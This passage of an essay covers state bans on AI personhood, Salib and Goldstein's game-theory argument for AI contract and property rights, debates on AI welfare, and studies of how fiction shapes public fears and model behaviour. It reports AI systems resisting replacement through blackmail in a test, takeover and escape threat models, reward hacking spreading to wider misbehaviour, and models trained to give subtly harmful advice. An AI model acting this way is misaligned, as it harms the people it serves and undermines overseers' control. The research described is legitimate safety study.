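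Nichols said granting personhood to nature and AI made people's rights "coequal" with theirs. She admitted that nobody was attempting this in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". Her examples from elsewhere were an orangutan that had moved to Florida and a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were supposedly about to get workers' rights. She told senators the farming industry had raised the subject because it was worried about rights for livestock. One senator said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

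Utah followed in March 2024 with a law that says a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, animals, plants, land, weather or astronomical objects. The bill's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, mainly objected to environmentalists who used personhood "as a weapon". Campaigners had wanted rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. A supporter from his district warned that if legislators extended the word "person" to lakes and rodents, "you're going to change what humanity is".

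North Dakota has no such ban, though it sometimes appears on lists of states that do. A 2023 bill there would have denied personhood to AI, corporations and government bodies. Legislators removed the ban and passed only a general definition of "person", as Liebman explains in a footnote.

Liebman, who runs a university programme on justice for animals, criticises these laws, but the speeches he quotes support his reading of them. The sponsors in Idaho and Utah wanted to protect human dignity and existing industries, mostly from legal personhood for animals and lakes. They hardly mentioned fear of a machine more intelligent than people. The laws may not last. Utah's definition of a governmental entity includes the state legislature, but a later legislature can repeal the law as easily as any other. An animal-rights group challenged Utah's law in January 2025, and a court dismissed the case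 that May without deciding whether the law was valid.

Both states still recognise companies as legal persons. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with this, because an AI system could run a company. The system would own nothing in its own name, but it could spend the company's money and sign its contracts, much as Wintermute acts through its owners' business in *Neuromancer*.

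Representative Thaddeus Claggett's bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would close this loophole. Its purpose is "to declare artificial intelligence systems nonsentient and to prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood". According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business.

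Claggett's reasons differ from those given in Idaho and Utah. In Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he says that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised the same worry about liability in 2017. Claggett also gives a religious reason, that human beings are made in the image of God and a synthetic intelligence is not. Fox News reports a third aim, to keep people firmly in control of machines as they come to act more like humans. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the bill at a hearing in November 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025).

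The rule on liability is sensible, and it would work without the rest of the bill. The declaration that AI is nonsentient is odder, because sentience is a matter of fact. A legislature can change how the law treats AI, but it cannot change whether AI is sentient by declaring that it isn't. The Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* still showed the bill in committee in April 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year.

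Federal law has no comparable ban. The general definition of "person" for acts of Congress, which Liebman quotes, includes individuals, companies, partnerships and societies, and does not mention AI. The White House accord of September 2026 deals only with what companies should do.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, think bans like these could make conflict with machines more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider a future AI of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The AI might escape control, but it could also lose a fight. Its owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and the police and courts would side with the owner.

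They describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes simply switching the AI off or retraining it. An attack by the AI means taking power away from people permanently. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters at this stage:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
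| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI therefore does better by attacking, no matter what people do, and the same is true of people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

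Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects its owner to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose this right gives the AI 1,500 of the 5,000 that people would gain from exploiting a peaceful AI. The AI would get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 from fighting, and people would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 from leaving it alone. But if exploiting a peaceful AI were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 2,999, so they would do better by leaving it alone. People might also take the right away later, and the AI would know this.

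Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a small deal like this, but not an AI's promise never to destroy humanity, because after a breach there might be no court left. In their model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends the trade for good. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

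That total is less reassuring than it looks because the model assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in all, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI might keep those earnings. Only future trade would then count in favour of peace, and the AI would have a reason to attack as soon as it expected fewer than 1,667 further exchanges.

The model also treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the future counts for nearly as much as the present. Suppose that after each exchange there is a 0.1 per cent chance that trade will stop for some unrelated reason, such as a newer model replacing the AI. The parties can then expect 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000, even if they are willing to continue for longer. For expected trade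 to be worth more than 5,000, the chance of stopping has to be below 0.06 per cent. Larger gains from each exchange would solve the problem, but nobody knows how large the gains would be.

Each side must also trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that in the new game lasting trade is stable, but so is mutual attack, because neither side wants to be the only one that keeps the peace. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a player should choose it only when at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other will too, but if it is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. They expect trade to be worth far more than war, and they want people to grant the rights early, as a sign of good faith, while humans could still easily dominate the machines.

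They support the argument with studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were important trading partners and still went to war in 1914. The traders in these studies also had families and neighbours to lose and, unlike AI systems, could not copy themselves.

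### Whether rights would make the machine stronger

One objection to giving AIs property rights is that an AI could buy computers, weapons or political influence and escape what little control people had over it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, to reproduce and to keep their activities private, which humans usually have. They would also attach duties to an AI's property, such as reporting how it uses its computing power, and set penalties by how much a violation helped it gain power, even if nobody had been harmed yet.

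They also argue that a stronger AI would still have reasons to trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 100 units of research or 20 repairs, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both. But if it gives her 4 units of research for 2 repairs, she gets four times the research she could have done in that hour. The AI saves a tenth of an hour, in which it can do 10 units of research, so it gains 6.

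This is the economists' principle of comparative advantage. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not guarantee that the person can live on her wages. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if machines run short of something people need to survive, such as energy.

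A stronger AI could also demand better terms. In another of their examples, war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each could expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting and should accept any peace that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from war and people only 8. Both would still prefer some peaceful division, but people might get little more than 8 per cent.

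Salib and Goldstein's main reply to the objection is that rights cannot make conflict more likely, because without rights it is practically certain. That follows from the payoffs in their first table, so anyone who doubts those payoffs can reject it. Suppose the chance of conflict without rights is only 10 per cent and people would lose half of such conflicts, so the risk of defeat is 5 per cent. If rights cut the chance of conflict to 6 per cent but made the AI so rich that people would lose 90 per cent of conflicts, the risk of defeat would rise to 5.4 per cent. The case for rights is strongest if a dangerous machine already exists and nobody can safely switch it off. Salib and Goldstein say a ban on creating such machines might be wise, if feasible.

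The proposal also has the practical difficulty of deciding who the legal person would be. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model, a court would have to determine whether one copy or all of them signed a contract, and whether the next version inherits the debt. Salib and Goldstein leave this question open.

### Machines that might suffer, and machines that seem to

Some philosophers want AI systems to be protected for their own sake. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future. They did not claim that any existing system was conscious, but they asked companies to acknowledge the question, assess their systems and prepare policies. In August 2025 Anthropic let some versions of Claude end conversations with persistently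 abusive users, partly as an easy precaution in case the model's welfare mattered.

This argument for acting under uncertainty is reasonable for modest precautions, but more demanding ones are harder to justify. If every copy of a program that might be conscious had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win an election. But if such programs could suffer and had no protection, a programmer could create billions of suffering beings with a few keystrokes. Liebman reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI for this reason.

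Salib and Goldstein prefer to avoid the question of whether an AI is conscious, because scientists disagree about what consciousness is but can observe how a machine behaves. They add that contract and property rights might benefit a conscious AI more than rights designed for its welfare, since it could choose for itself what to bargain for.

Mustafa Suleyman, who had called AI a new digital species in 2024, fears that people will grant AI rights because it seems conscious. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that companies could build "seemingly conscious AI" within two or three years, mostly with existing techniques. Such a system would remember its users, have a consistent personality, pursue goals and claim to have experiences. He saw no evidence that current systems were conscious, but expected many people to believe they were and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted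 companies to agree not to build systems that seem conscious.

Suleyman is right that a chatbot's claim to have feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who have them. But a denial would be equally poor evidence if a company had trained the chatbot to give it. If a later system did have experiences, his policy would remove one of the few signs that might prompt someone to investigate. Researchers could still look for other evidence in the system's internal workings if they had funding.

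Suleyman and Claggett would refuse AI personhood partly to keep people in charge of increasingly capable machines, while Salib and Goldstein would grant some of it because they fear such machines even more. They disagree about where a machine's power would come from. If an AI can get money and allies only through legal rights, refusing those rights keeps it weak. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their code on the company's servers without any right to own property. If an AI can get money and allies by breaking into computers or persuading people, refusing it rights removes its lawful means of pursuing its goals and leaves the unlawful ones.

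Part of Salib and Goldstein's bargain might be possible without making an AI a legal person. American states already let an owner leave money in trust for a dog, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. A human trustee spends the money on the dog's care. Legislators could allow similar trusts to pay for an AI's computing time. The AI would then have something to lose by misbehaving, and a human would control the money, but the AI could not sue the trustee it relied on.

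## What the stories do to opinion, policy and AI models

People who think the fear of AI is exaggerated often blame science fiction. The Royal Society's *AI narratives*, a web page about a joint project with the University of Cambridge, traces the popular picture of AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence to "hundreds of years of stories". The researcher Jenn Chubb writes in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) that science fiction influences policy decisions and the development of robots.

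It is hard to show that stories cause changes in opinion, policy or AI models. If a survey found that people who watch many robot films are more afraid of robots, the films might have frightened them, or frightened people might like such films. To tell the difference, researchers have to give a story to some people and withhold it from others. They have done this with newspaper headlines, and something similar with the text that AI models learn from, but nobody can run such an experiment on presidents' policy decisions.

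### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at Cambridge, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs, with each fear arising from the hope it is paired with. Medicine that lets people live forever might leave them more machine than human. Machines that do all the work would leave people without jobs. A perfect artificial friend could make human friends seem too much trouble, and weapons clever enough to defeat any enemy might turn on their owners. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends largely on people staying in control.

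Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (*Scary Robots*, 2019) asked 1,078 people in the UK about the eight ideas. The table shows how many had heard of each idea and how many were concerned about it, defined as choosing 1, 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited).

| Hope | Heard of it | Concerned | Matching fear | Heard of it | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | Inhumanity | 13% | 38% |
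| Ease | 53% | 13% | Obsolescence | 55% | 51% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | Alienation | 20% | 51% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | Uprising | 44% | 45% |

More respondents worried about losing their usefulness, or about people preferring machines to each other, than about an uprising, the classic science fiction plot. The label "uprising" is also misleading, because respondents read that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", which someone could accept without expecting a revolt. About 30 per cent thought this likely and 16 per cent unlikely. None of the eight statements mentioned machines that people cannot understand, so the survey did not measure how common that fear was.

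The researchers also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14, or about 2 per cent, mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. This is weak evidence for or against the influence of fiction, because the researchers did not ask people where their ideas came from. Someone who mentioned robots might have been thinking of a half-forgotten film or of a robot vacuum cleaner at home.

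The UK government's repeated survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found growing pessimism about AI's effect on society after 2022, even as people learned more about it and a third of them came to use chatbots at least once a month. If the fear came mainly from fiction, this familiarity might be expected to reduce it. People's worries were often practical. Desmarais (2026), in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, reports a King's College London survey in which most people feared that AI would destroy more jobs than it created.

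### Why the stories are frightening

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is the usual source for the claim that stories about AI have serious consequences. It summarises four workshops with more than 150 people, including scientists, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The participants worried that false fears could lead to excessive regulation or keep people from using helpful systems, while false hopes could create a bubble. They also thought that stories about killer robots drew attention away from less dramatic problems, such as biased software.

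The workshops produced two good explanations for the gloom. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world is dull to read about. Films are also expensive to make, so studios prefer to copy earlier successes, which helps explain why *The Terminator* (1984) had five sequels by 2019. One participant analysed film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring subject in films about AI.

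Both explanations weaken the case that fiction creates the fear. If studios make what sells, frightening films may be popular because people already worry about losing control. People in the Royal Society's public discussions of machine learning expressed the same concern when talking about ordinary uses in health care and policing.

The workshops relied mostly on expert opinion and on comparisons with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. The write-up names no law or regulation that resulted from a story about AI, and its list of future research includes a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers. Not everyone at the workshops thought frightening stories were harmful, and some thought fear of nuclear power had helped make the people who worked on it careful about safety.

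In a survey of 379 older adults, published in 2016 by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. This is the opposite of the popular claim that films make people fear robots, but it is only a correlation, and people who like robots may remember more of them.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. The headlines came with short summaries, and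 ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed people's average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
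| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. They corrected for the number of tests because, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would probably succeed by luck. After the correction, only +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 were clearly different from zero. The one result that suggested distraction, −0.42, narrowly missed the threshold and did not appear again in the larger third study.

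Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so the experiments are good evidence that warnings cause people to take catastrophe more seriously. The effect is small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers did not check whether it lasted. They found no consistent sign that the warnings made people care less about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. When Hoes announced the paper on social media, she contrasted such harms with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but accepts the result, because any bias the phrase reveals would have pushed Hoes towards the opposite finding.

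The experiments measured people's concern, not how legislatures use their limited time, so they cannot fully settle the charge of distraction. They also tested headlines rather than fiction. A two-hour film might have a larger effect because viewers get to know the characters, or a smaller one because they know the story is invented.

Alarming people is also different from getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction mobilise the public less than warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such subjects, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work.

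### Whether East Asia shares the fear

According to a common theory, the fear is Western. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a press release, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a Japanese schoolboy. Nevejans also told the European Parliament that the fear of robots is Western.

The contrast depends on which stories one chooses. Osamu Tezuka created the friendly robot Astro Boy, but in a late-1960s volume of his comic *Phoenix*, computers govern the last human cities and start the nuclear war that destroys them. In the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program escapes its makers, declares itself a living being and asks for political asylum.

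Surveys support the theory only in part. In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked 467 people in seven countries about robots. The Americans had the least negative attitudes, and the Japanese were less positive than the researchers had expected. About half the participants came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were hardly typical of their countries.

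Concern about AI, by contrast, does seem to be lower, though not absent, in at least part of East Asia. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The share in Japan was also well below that in the United States. These figures cover every kind of concern, from lost jobs to fake videos.

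The surveys also don't show that stories caused the difference in attitudes. They show a correlation between where people live and how they feel about AI, and fiction is one of many things that vary from country to country. Japan and South Korea, for example, have large electronics industries and ageing populations that may need machines to do more of the work. People who expect AI to look after their parents and employ their children have reasons to welcome it, whatever they watched as children.

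### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses his home computer to look for unreleased video games and accidentally connects to the machine that controls America's nuclear missiles. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer prepares to launch. It stops only after simulating every possible war and finding that nobody wins.

In *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes the film's influence. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot to his advisers and a group of congressmen and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September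 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting them.

Reagan probably did ask the question, since there were many witnesses. But officials had been working on the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that people could break into shared computers remotely, and he later led a Pentagon study of the danger. President Carter signed a directive on protecting government communications in 1977, and the Pentagon set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. In the summer of 1983, the FBI also caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

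Ware had also advised the film's writers. *WarGames* may therefore have mattered mainly by bringing an expert's old warning to a president who had not heard it. The film might have led to an earlier directive, but Kaplan's account cannot show that the directive would not have been issued without it.

The written evidence from Congress is stronger. In 1984 a House committee reporting on the first federal computer crime law cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines. Legislators plainly found the film a useful illustration, although they might have passed the law anyway.

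The directive and the law both dealt with people who break into computers, so if the film changed policy, it did so by making people afraid of hackers. Neither measure addressed the more disturbing part of the plot, in which a machine cannot tell a game from a war and its operators cannot stop it.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a Russian submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests.

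The link between the two comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him at Camp David. Reed told the Associated Press that if the president had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. By Reed's account, Biden may well have been worried beforehand. Reed also mentioned fake pictures of the president and software that can imitate a voice, and Biden could have learned about both without a film.

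The timing makes it unlikely that the film had a large effect. Biden's staff had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and the heads of leading AI companies had come to the White House in May 2023. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Nine days later, when seven companies promised to test their models before release, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order.

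Both cases are anecdotes, and Reed had an obvious reason to give reporters a good story on the day of the signing. A historian could get better evidence by comparing drafts of the order from before and after the Camp David screening. If a section on rogue AI appeared only afterwards, the film would be a plausible reason.

### Whether models learn to play the villain

In 2018, stories could affect AI mainly through people. A Cambridge researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) suggested that stories could also affect it more directly, by entering "the language and data that feeds into actual AI systems".

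A language model first learns to continue text by training on billions of pages, including novels, film plots and articles about AI. Its developers then have it write as an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in its training text lie to people and resist being switched off, the assistant may be likely to do the same. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

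In May 2026 Anthropic blamed such text for Claude Opus 4's well-known blackmail attempts. A year earlier, it had tested the model in an invented company where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour "through science fiction stories". Leistner's headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), omits the "most likely".

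Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from the remedy it tried. Its paper *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude behaved better after further training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about its "constitution", the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The improvement carried over to tests that looked nothing like the stories. The blog post *Teaching Claude why the buried finding* says that there were about 12,000 stories and that they showed AIs with good mental health, for example staying calm.

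But the researchers have shown only that good stories help, not that bad ones did the damage. A remedy can work without revealing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that a lack of aspirin didn't cause. Anthropic also got good results from simple conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice, and these contained no science fiction.

### Changing what a model reads

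In the best test so far, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed text about AI in general and about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, about 9 per cent of the total. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus many machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. These documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction and film plots.

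The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model could make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. One set of situations was also covered in the added documents. A second set, based on textbooks, tested whether the effect spread further.

| What the model read | Chose the misaligned action: situations in the added documents | Chose the misaligned action: other situations |
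|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is evidence that the stories affected the models' behaviour, because the models differed in little except the documents they were trained on. It is stronger evidence that stories about good AIs help than that stories about bad AIs do harm. Extra documents about bad AIs raised the rate by only 6 points in the situations they described and not at all in the others. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent might reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave.

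Companies also train a model further before they release it. When Tice and colleagues did this with all four versions, the one trained on text about good AIs still did best. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained on extra examples of bad AI behaviour did slightly better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to correct. In other versions, though, they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, and some of the harm lasted through the further training.

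The results also call for caution because the researchers could afford to train each version only once, and because the models were far behind the leading ones and answered multiple-choice questions instead of doing real tasks. Most importantly for the claim about science fiction, the removed text included news and research as well as novels. Researchers would have to remove only the fiction to find out how much of the effect it caused.

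Other experiments show that documents can change how a model behaves. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the models had also been trained on documents that separated this kind of cheating from being bad. In another study, published on Anthropic's research blog, two models were trained on documents explaining the values their developers wanted, then on examples of good behaviour. The rate of misalignment in one set of tests fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these reductions.

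### Stories without any machines

A model may pick up bad habits even from stories that are not about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after further training on 6,000 short stories about people helping other people. In 100 of them, someone insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Another AI then played a user asking for help with everyday problems that the stories had not covered. The model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which this user turned rude, for instance by recommending that someone bypass a circuit breaker, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 per cent of conversations.

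The model also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. In one test, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the model mostly talked about bees. In another test, it took on more of the habits and moral beliefs of characters from universities such as Yale and Cambridge than of otherwise identical characters from less famous ones.

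These experiments also show causation, but under artificial conditions. The researchers trained finished models on a small, concentrated set of stories with hardly any plot, whereas a novel is a tiny part of a model's original training data. If the same pattern holds in original training, a tyrant like Colossus, who sounds nothing like a chatbot, may be a fairly harmless influence. HAL, who is polite and helpful until the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, would be a worse influence, and so might a human butler who poisons his employer.
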